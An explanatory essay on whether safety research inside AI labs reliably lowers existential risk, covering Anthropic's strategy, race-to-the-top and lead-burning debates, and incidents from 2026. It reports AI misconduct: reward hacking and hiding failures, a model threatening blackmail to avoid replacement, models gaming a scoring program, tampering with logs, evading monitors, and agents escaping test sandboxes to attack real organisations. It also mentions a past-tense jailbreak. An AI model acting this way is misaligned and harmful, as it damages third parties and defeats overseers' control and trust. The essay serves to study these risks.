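# Whether safety research inside AI labs reliably reduces existential risk

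## What is safety research in an AI lab, and what does "reliably" require?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it takes place inside AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of a lab's staff work to make its models more capable, while others study how those models could go wrong and try to prevent it. Many people in the field hope that the safety work will lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but they disagree about how far it can be relied on to do so.

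The scenario they discuss most is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions that would all have to be met. The systems would need the ability to undermine human control, for instance by hiding their behaviour or evading shutdown. They would need a tendency to use that ability. And people would have to deploy them somewhere that gave them the opportunity. The harmful tendency could arise without malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Researchers call such a mismatch misalignment, and alignment is the work of getting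 a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Experts disagree sharply about the danger. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Catastrophic misuse requires only a capable AI system, which need not be misaligned, and a person who wants to do great harm with it. The most serious worries are engineered pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of biological risk from their models, and that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. Even a terrible attack would not necessarily be existential. As *How Could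 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, an account of existential harm has to connect the damage to a permanent endpoint, and a high score on a capability test does not establish that connection. A pandemic from which civilisation never recovered would qualify, as would a small group using AI to seize power permanently.

### What lab safety teams do

Alignment training changes a model's behavior by changing what the training rewards. A coding model that cannot fix a fault will sometimes hide the failure, because its training rewarded code that appeared to work. An alignment team might change the training task so that the model scores higher for reporting the failure. Interpretability researchers study the numerical activity inside a model that produces its answers. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team studied concepts of emotion inside a language model to find out why such models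 sometimes act as though they had feelings. Researchers hope similar methods will one day expose a model's hidden aims.

Other staff test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team that examines what its models could mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. One common method is the uplift study, which measures how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker can do. For example, testers might give two groups of novices the same biology task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Monitoring begins once a model is in use. A second program might check the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before acting, and alert an engineer if the plan includes switching off a log. Safeguards block dangerous requests, such as one for help growing a pathogen, but they can fail in simple ways. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who got past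 models' trained refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Anthropic has a safeguards research team that works on resistance to such tricks.

Not all of this work bears on existential risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad conception of the field, preventing any harm from AI, with a narrower one that prioritizes catastrophe. Lab teams do both kinds of work. A filter against abusive images or a model that responds better to a suicidal user succeeds by the broad standard but may do nothing to prevent loss of control.

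Capability research uses the same models and chips as safety research, and often the same methods, but its purpose is to make models able to do more. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a lab's computing power among capability research, safety research and service to customers. While a chip is running a safety experiment, it can't be used for the other two. Gan's starting scenario assumes that 50% goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety.

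The boundary is less clear in practice than in such a model. An undated forum post, *when is ai safety research harmful*, distinguishes two meanings of "capability": what a system can do, and how well people can use it to get what they want. Alignment training almost by definition helps people get what they want, so it tends to make a better product even when it adds no new ability.

### Five conditions for lowering existential risk

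A safety team's paper reduces risk only if its result is correct, the result holds for the more capable systems that matter, and a lab adopts it. Its capability spillover, the speed-up in AI capabilities that it causes as a side effect, must add less risk than the result removes. If the result encourages a lab to make a riskier release, that added risk must also be smaller than the amount by which the result makes the release safer.

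A hypothetical case shows how much can go wrong between a laboratory test and real use. A lab's coding model works for days at a time on the lab's own software, and the safety team worries that it will report faulty work as sound. The team builds a detector that uses the model's internal activity to flag reports that seem dishonest. In a test, the detector flags 95 of 100 dishonest reports that the researchers deliberately induced.

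That score may mean less than it appears to. The researchers produced the dishonest reports by instructing the model to lie, so the detector may have learned to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked that it might be under evaluation when Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined it. These remarks were so frequent that Apollo concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. The researchers would need to test their detector on faults that nobody planted.

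Even if the detector works on this year's model, it may not work on the stronger systems that worry people most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, places the threshold for civilisational concern at "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and can work alone for weeks, in millions of copies (Amodei, 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes safety research as extending a "safety range" and general AI research as pushing forward a "capability frontier", with trouble starting when the frontier leaves the range. The detector could stop working because a later model represents dishonesty differently, or because of how the lab uses it. If the lab penalises the next model during training whenever the detector flags dishonesty, the model may become honest, or it may learn to lie without being detected. Bengio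 and colleagues report that penalties of this kind can lead to outputs that evade monitoring.

A lab also has to use the detector. If the detector slows the model by a tenth and stops one honest job in 200, the managers responsible for the product may use it on only a small sample of the work, or wait. Such neglect is common; the Singapore contributors write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. How many labs must adopt a measure depends on what it does. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave two examples in October 2025 in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. If three of ten equally advanced labs protect their models from theft, the world gains almost nothing, because a state that wants to steal a model will take one from the other seven. If three of ten protect their models from sabotage, the world has three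 models it can trust. The detector is like protection from sabotage, since it does some good even if only one lab runs it.

Meanwhile, engineers may find that the detector shows them exactly where the coding model goes wrong, and use it to train a better model two months sooner. All other safety work then has two months less, so the detector reduces risk overall only if its safety benefit outweighs the harm from that lost time.

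The last condition concerns what managers do once they feel safer. The lab used to require a human review before the model could change its own training software, but it dropped that requirement once it had the detector. This is reasonable if the detector is as good as the managers believe, but dangerous otherwise. The post *when is ai safety research harmful* argues that a developer will accept more risk than the world should, because it weighs the danger to itself and leaves out most of the harm to everyone else, including people not yet born. Research that brings the danger just below the developer's own limit can therefore trigger a release that is still a very bad bet for humanity. An incorrect result that nobody relies on only wastes some money and computing power, but managers who rely on one may take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

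### "Robustly positive" and "good on average"

Work is robustly positive if it lowers existential risk under every plausible set of assumptions. It is good on average if it lowers the risk when we weight each set of assumptions by its probability, even though it does harm under some of them.

The detector illustrates the gap, again with invented numbers. Without the detector, the lab has a 50% chance of releasing its next model. Releasing it carries a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, and holding it back carries none, so the total risk is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5%. With the detector, the chance of release rises to 70%, and later models arrive sooner, which adds half a percentage point of risk. Whether the detector reduces the total risk then depends on how much it lowers the risk of a release.

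| | Without the detector | With it, favourable assumptions | With it, unfavourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of release | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Risk of catastrophe if released | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| Added risk from faster progress | none | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Total risk | 5% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

On the favourable assumptions, alignment is only moderately hard and failures come in degrees, so a detector that catches most lies removes most of the danger. On the unfavourable ones, alignment is very hard, the managers do not know it, and failure is all-or-nothing. Models then look safe until their abilities jump, and the detector misses the lie that matters. The forum post identifies these same variables as deciding whether safety work helps or harms. With the other numbers fixed, the detector helps only if it brings the risk of a release below about 6.4%.

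Someone who gives the favourable assumptions a 60% chance expects a total risk of 4.7%, slightly better than 5%, and should call the project good on average. But there is still a 40% chance that the team has made the world more dangerous, so the project is not robustly positive. At even odds, the expected total is 5.05%, which makes the project slightly harmful on average.

Karnofsky thinks the odds for real projects are about this close to even. Asked whether a careful person could expect 60/40 odds of doing good or only 51/49, he said he tends to think "it's worse than 51/49". An alignment technique might draw effort away from another that would have worked, persuade people that the problem was closer to a solution than it was, or help some group of humans seize power. Part of his doubt lies outside the question here. He was judging effects over billions of years and wondered whether AI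 might run the future better than humanity, which is already settled for anyone who counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put work on interpretability, alignment and security nearer 60/40 over the next 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky said he would probably agree that narrower aims make such odds more reasonable.

He also accepted that many safety projects together have better odds of helping than any single project, because independent errors tend to cancel. But this advantage grows slowly with the number of projects. If 100 independent projects of equal size each have a 51% chance of helping, the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones only about 54% of the time; with 10,000 projects, they do so about 98% of the time. The assumption of independence is weak, because projects inside a handful of labs feed into the same few release decisions. If those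 decisions go wrong, many projects can do harm at once.

Researchers worried about such effects before today's models existed. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked each which line of work would reduce existential risk most and whether it could backfire. Many objected when he framed the second question as whether the work could speed up AI, since all useful safety research can do that to some degree. Ajeya Cotra compared developers to drivers in fog, on ground with piles of gold, hidden spikes and a cliff at the end. She would clear the fog even though the drivers would then go faster. Richard Ngo considered work "robust" if it advanced understanding, because understanding nearly always helps in ways nobody can foresee. Adam Gleave was less comfortable, and said that the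 safety community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". The sample was small, and McLean did not claim that it represented the field. Cotra's comparison also relies on the adoption condition, because the drivers must turn once they see the cliff.

Nobody can yet replace the invented numbers with real ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) concedes that no one has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, extra computing for safety cuts the probability from 75% to 51% on one starting assumption and from 25% to 14% on another, but the model takes judgments about the risk as inputs. If "reliably" meant robustly positive in the strict sense, hardly any work on AI would qualify; Karnofsky advises people who want that kind of certainty to consider farm animal welfare or global poverty. A more workable standard requires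 a gain under the assumptions that informed people take seriously, and a way to discover that a result has failed before a lab relies on it for a release.

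## Why do it in a lab at the frontier?

The plainest reason for safety researchers to work inside an AI lab is access to its newest models. Testing whether a safety method still works on the newest model requires that model, and for months the company that trained it may have the only copies. Defenders add that a lab can put a method into its products at once, that a careful and successful lab can win competitors and lawmakers over to its approach, and that a lab with a lead could one day use that lead to work on safety. These reasons justify different amounts of speed, because useful experiments need a model close to the frontier, while using a lead for safety requires being ahead of competitors.

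Most of the recent argument concerns Anthropic, because Dario Amodei says that reasoning of this kind led to the company's founding.

### Access and adoption

According to an early forum post, *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, Anthropic's leaders believed that nobody could solve alignment separately from building advanced AI. Researchers have no theory that explains how large neural networks produce their behaviour, so they learn most by running experiments on current models. The results might one day support a more general theory. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the strongest models, researchers need access to those models to study it.

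A customer can send a model questions and read its answers, but a lab's own staff can also inspect the model's internal activity, search its training data for the examples that led to a particular behavior, and retrain a copy with one thing changed. The lie detector described earlier reads internal activity, so a researcher with only a customer's access could not build it. Outsiders can do such work on models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), but Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private.

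Some of those models may never reach the public. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays a November 2026 Axios report for which more than two dozen people described internal debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that their company could safely release its most capable models. The debates covered whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones. If the labs keep their strongest systems internal, outsiders will be able to test them only by invitation. The report also shows that close access to the models had not reassured these employees.

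A lab's computing power matters less for running a single experiment than for retraining models. Parekh compares a 36-hour research run inside a lab, which uses 31 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), with the about 3 million that a subscriber paying $200 a month could use in the same time. At list prices, the lab's run would cost about $1,250. A university group could afford that, but could not afford to retrain a frontier model several times to find out which change removes a fault.

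Safety measures are easier to adopt inside a lab because the people who find a problem work for the company that can fix it. Anthropic's protections against biological misuse are a good example. In an October 2026 public reply to a critic, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put very strong biological safeguards on its models because its uplift trials gave worrying results, and that it had since seen and blocked possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons. A university team with the same results would have had to persuade a company to act on them. The evidence is the company's own account, and it concerns misuse, where a filter is an obvious remedy, while there may be no equivalent remedy for a model that conceals its aims.

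Neither argument requires a lab to go as fast as it can. A lab can also give outsiders access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. If they can run the same experiments as staff, the access argument supports letting outside researchers in as much as it supports working for the lab. They still can't order changes to the product, so the adoption argument holds up better than the access argument.

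### Race to the top

Both arguments so far concern one company's models, but Amodei wants Anthropic to improve every company's models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how a "race to the top" should work. A careful lab publishes its safety methods, which competitors can adopt. Its good practices attract talented people, so competitors copy those practices to keep hiring. Its detailed public reports on risk help society supervise the whole industry. He denies that the phrase means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

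In notes on *Core Views on AI Safety*, an earlier statement of Anthropic's strategy, the software researcher Andy Matuschak found no explanation of why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, and no discussion of the incentives that push founders, funders and staff to go faster. Amodei now has an answer to the first complaint. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new hires to tell this to the companies they turned down. Almost every time, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Even managers who don't care about the risk have a reason to act, because they are losing good engineers. Amodei says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

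In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens, but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, and so mislead the company they reject. Candidates can also see whether a lab has published a safety policy, but not whether its internal tests would catch a deceptive model. Competition for staff will therefore spread visible practices more easily than effective ones.

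The pseudonymous CA23, one of Anthropic's sharper critics, concedes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that the company has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. Embedded evaluators may become another example of Anthropic influencing other labs. Amodei proposed them, Anthropic adopted them without waiting for anyone else, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then called for similar steps across the industry. We would expect this order of events if the race to the top works. But the recommendation doesn't mean other labs will adopt these steps, and the White House may have had its own reasons for making it.

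A leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic makes its competitors race towards both better practices and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how good the best practices are. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, in which case spreading those choices may be worth some lost time. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. If he is right, an industry that copied Anthropic perfectly would still fail, and would do so sooner. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei also says that companies that aren't leading can have some influence of this kind.

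In October, Amodei answered Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed nine things that seemed to contradict Anthropic's account of itself. The replies, which Mowshowitz summarises, fall into three groups.

| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; deals for $500 billion of computing power; heavy spending on automating AI research; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business, which predates his call for a slower pace |
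| Dropping the commitment to pause alone; adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | The company needed the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that played down hacking by Claude; a remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft federal bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Before taking up Calvin's points, Amodei had listed choices from the past year that had cost Anthropic money. Besides the biological safeguards, these included support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, when AI regulation was unpopular, and the delayed release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had also clashed with the US Department of War, supported export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China. It had published long risk reports and made a 5% stock contribution to a public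 benefit fund. Amodei said these choices far outweighed Calvin's examples.

Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial and doesn't think any of the choices was a scheme, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. We can learn little from a forced choice about what a company will do when it is free to choose. The sacrifices also differ in how much they bear on existential risk. The biological safeguards and the Mythos delay directly restricted dangerous abilities, while a gift of stock doesn't by itself make any model safer. Anthropic has also made all these sacrifices while staying at the frontier, so we don't yet know whether it would give up that position.

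### Influence on governments

Commercial success also makes politicians more willing to listen to a lab, as CA23 concedes. Officials writing rules for frontier models need to know what those models can do and which tests are practical, and the companies know most about both. When a leading developer supports a rule, its competitors find it harder to argue that nobody could comply. Amodei cites SB 53 as evidence, saying that Anthropic played a key role and argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. Many other groups also worked on the bill, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to Anthropic.

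Safety research can inform policymakers directly. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude the job of handling email at a fictional company. Claude learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The researchers wanted a result vivid enough to make misalignment real to people who had never thought about it. An experiment like this could reduce risk without improving any model, if officials draw the right lesson. But a scenario chosen for its effect on an audience may be a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

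Influence is useful only if the company gives good advice. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls that when he worked at Anthropic, its policy staff aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser. He believes many of his former colleagues sincerely want to do good, and grants that the company has made serious sacrifices. But he thinks large organisations can't coordinate around anything as subtle as the actual good, so Anthropic's staff will tend to do whatever increases its power, as long as they can still see themselves as the good guys. If he is right, the company's influence would keep growing whether or not its advice reduced the danger.

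The draft bill on Calvin's list shows some of what can go wrong. Anthropic shared it with a small number of congressional offices, and a version reached the press in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous deployments, and would make it very hard for the federal executive to block a system. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he added that a company that gives Congress a template also sets the starting point for everyone else's bargaining.

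By the end of November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The company had helped pass a state safety law but had also circulated a text that would have weakened such laws, and its public position became firmer after critics read the leaked text. The influence argument looks stronger when outsiders can see what a lab is asking for.

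### Burning the lead

A leading lab could also stop improving its models for a while and use the time for safety. People call this burning the lead. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends it as a fallback. "SURA" is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that a careful lab should stop now even if its competitors carry on. Alexander would much prefer a worldwide pause lasting decades. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the labs that worry about alignment to be ready to do the following:

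1. They get as far as possible ahead of the strongest company that does not share their concern.
2. When their models are on the brink of superintelligence, they agree among themselves to stop capability work.
3. They put their effort into alignment for as long as their joint lead lasts.
4. Just before the pursuing company would overtake them, they release a superintelligent system that they hope is aligned.

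The labs wait until the last stage to pause because safety research is more useful then. They would experiment on systems very similar to the one they plan to release, and those systems could do much of the research. A pause today would give them the same number of months, but with weaker models. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but thinks it is hard to find a better one if the race can't be stopped.

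The plan needs a real lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month. CA23 also argues, from the company's conduct, that Anthropic is already following a version of this plan: it means to race to the most capable AI it can control, use up its lead, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a use of AI that ends the danger from everybody else's. Amodei denies that he is trying to outrun unsafe developers, which contradicts this reading. The estimate matters either way, because a lab with so short a lead would have to find another source of time for safety at the end.

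A short lead leaves less time for research than its length suggests. Suppose managers need ten days to decide that the moment has come, and the final training and testing take another 14. A 30-day lead then leaves six days for research, and a 180-day lead leaves 156. The second lead is six times as long but gives 26 times as much research time. If AI models made the work ten times faster, the shorter lead would allow the equivalent of two months of research and the longer one more than four years.

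Cooperation could lengthen the lead. If Anthropic is three weeks ahead of its nearest competitor and that competitor joins the pause, the lead that counts is over the next company. Alexander's plan depends on this cooperation. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he accepts that the safety-minded companies might not manage to agree.

A leading lab's advances also spread to its competitors. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) believes that Anthropic has sped up China's progress through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A lab has to sell access to its current model to pay for the next one, and that access gives competitors something to copy. It could keep its best model private, but it would lose the revenue.

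Next, managers have to recognise when to stop capability work. If they stop too early, they use up their lead on models that are not yet the dangerous kind, but if they wait too long, the dangerous system is already running inside the company. No agreed test marks the point, and another week of capability work will always look acceptable. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, makes a similar point about agreements to pause only if others do. Such agreements require companies to act on ambiguous evidence and on guesses about each other's behaviour, which companies rarely do.

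Irving suggests that one lab should stop capability research first, on terms that fit its own teams, and move people to alignment and product work. If its competitors did not follow, it would resume training. The lab would lose some of its lead while models were still weaker, but it would learn whether it could carry out a pause at all, and whether anyone would join, while the consequences of a mistake were still tolerable.

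Anthropic has tried something much smaller. It will wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a first small step. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that there will be six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement (AI research done by AI systems themselves) takes off, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks. The rule has some value as a rehearsal because it makes managers leave a powerful tool unused, but the wait starts automatically, so they get no practice in deciding when to stop.

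Finally, the researchers have to make enough progress before time runs out. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up their work. If he is right, using up a lead of a few months to slow down would still end with the release of a system that nobody had good reason to trust.

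Alexander could accept all this and still want the plan, because without a pause the alternative may be to spend no time on alignment at all. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which humanity survives are ones where the fallback worked. That is a good reason to prepare alignment teams and negotiate with other labs, but a weaker reason to race, because a lab has to build its lead before anyone knows whether governments will agree to a pause. If they do agree, the time lost by racing can't be recovered.

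### The belief that one must lead

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that anyone can use the reasoning behind the plan. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he reduces it to the thought that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should get there first. An openly nationalist technology investor and a worried alignment researcher can both say this, and both will then speed up. Buterin borrows a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing between logical argument, which favours whoever is right, and violence, which works equally well for everyone. He groups racing to lead with violence. Alexander replies that he too wants a bargain, first among everyone including governments, and failing that among the most safety-minded companies. This shows that he does not want a race for its own sake, but each of several labs could still sincerely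 decide that it should be ahead.

Zarkesh thinks that this belief has changed how Anthropic sees other people. He joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. He still considers its leaders altruistic. He argues that if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, then keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and compromises that keep it ahead become easier to defend. The same belief gives staff a reason to think badly of competitors, because the more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the harder it is to justify Anthropic's speed. He noticed that anyone proposing a decision that might leave the company behind needed a very strong case.

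He sees the effect in Anthropic's history. He writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race, partly by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that its hostile view of its competitors and of China has held back cooperation.

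Zarkesh concedes that Anthropic has done valuable alignment research, set useful precedents on safety and transparency, and contributed enormously to public awareness of the risks. He also praises it for letting in embedded evaluators, delaying its next frontier training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. These decisions are the best reply to him, since they show that the company can sometimes choose to go slower.

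A defender of Anthropic could add that other labs might have raced just as hard without it. Zarkesh's view of its net effect is a former insider's judgement, and nobody can rerun the past six years to check it. A lab's suspicion that a competitor plans to cheat may also be correct rather than biased. Zarkesh answers that people inside the company are badly placed to tell, as he was until he left. He points out that OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text. Labs normally guard these figures because they reveal how fast a company is improving, and OpenAI had no promise that anyone would do the same. He calls this an olive branch, though he allows that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a slowdown agreement that uses the measure.

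His argument applies directly to burning the lead. If the labs most concerned about safety don't trust each other, they can't pool their leads, and each has only its own few weeks to use. Each lab's conviction that it must be first then helps to destroy the cooperation that would have made its lead useful.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that the heads of AI companies regularly admit to a sizeable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity. They carry on because they believe they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares isn't sure whether that is moral, but he is confident that anyone who takes on such a responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He thinks Anthropic's leaders fall short of this. When Anderson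 Cooper asked Amodei in a September 2026 interview whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, according to Soares.

Amodei can reply that he has publicly called for a slower pace and for new laws, and that Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. He also rejects part of the premise, because he thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that careful developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Someone who holds those views can keep building without hypocrisy. But to keep that promise, the company would have to notice that it was wrong, and Zarkesh complains that the people inside have strong reasons not to notice.

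## Has lab safety research made AI models safer so far?

By several measures, lab safety research has made AI models safer. Recent models are harder to misuse than earlier ones, and in tests they are far less likely to try to break out of the environments that contain them. But in the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations during tests, and neither company's existing safety work prevented the attacks. The newest models also increasingly identify situations as possible tests, which makes their good results harder to trust.

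### Filters against misuse

Outside testers have measured a clear improvement in the safeguards meant to stop people from using a model to do harm. Many of these safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, tested safeguards by timing its staff as they searched for a "universal jailbreak", meaning a single technique that defeats a model's protections across many kinds of harmful request. They needed minutes for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. They could still get past the protections of every system they tested, and the level of protection varied between companies.

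This is good evidence, because a government body did the measuring and a working jailbreak counts as a failure whether or not the model detected the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 records no critical jailbreak, although the model's filters also block some harmless requests. (Fable is the public version with strict filters, and Mythos is the same model with looser filters for approved users.) But several hours is not long for a skilled group, and such filters do little to prevent loss of control.

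### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days in total at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Earlier accounts described one or two agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that, by the investigators' count, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000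 messages and files.

OpenAI was using a standard test to measure the agents' hacking skill, but the agents tried to score well by cheating. According to Greenblatt's short summary (2026), they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. Safety work that concentrates on products can miss such a model. OpenAI's safeguards also failed to stop the activity for days. The agents left enough of a record for OpenAI and the outside investigators to reconstruct what happened, but further tampering would have made this much harder. Cotra, writing for herself on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot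 and possibly the last one.

Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents, which it reported on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

All four incidents happened during hacking exercises in which a Claude model had to retrieve a piece of hidden data from a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an outside system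 but stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work, so it carried on and entered somebody else's system.

Anthropic at first called these closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in a fuller assessment published in September, and conceded that it should not have based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

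To check, the researchers took the evidence that the internal research model had come across while deciding whether the internet was real, and showed it piece by piece to a fresh copy. The copy judged that 66% of the pieces pointed to a real network, while the model had read only 31% that way during the incident. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. The researchers also reran the model from the point where it had stopped. It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so its good behaviour in the original incident may have been luck.

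A separate incident makes it less likely that the configuration error was the whole explanation. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during its own hacking tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

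Anthropic's safety work had found this type of problem but not how severe it could be. Its earlier system cards (the test reports published with new models) had described milder cases, such as Claude Fable 5 talking itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical. But the auditors had never set a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. The company has now added such exercises to its standard tests and expects that other gaps remain.

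Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed the risk report behind that change in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was based only on the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

### Training a model to give up

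A model learns to cheat when a faulty training task rewards cheating, as happened with the coding model that hid its failures. Researchers call this reward hacking. Labs can remove the faulty tasks and also add tasks that teach restraint. Anthropic's researchers take an ordinary task, make it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and reward the model only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle.

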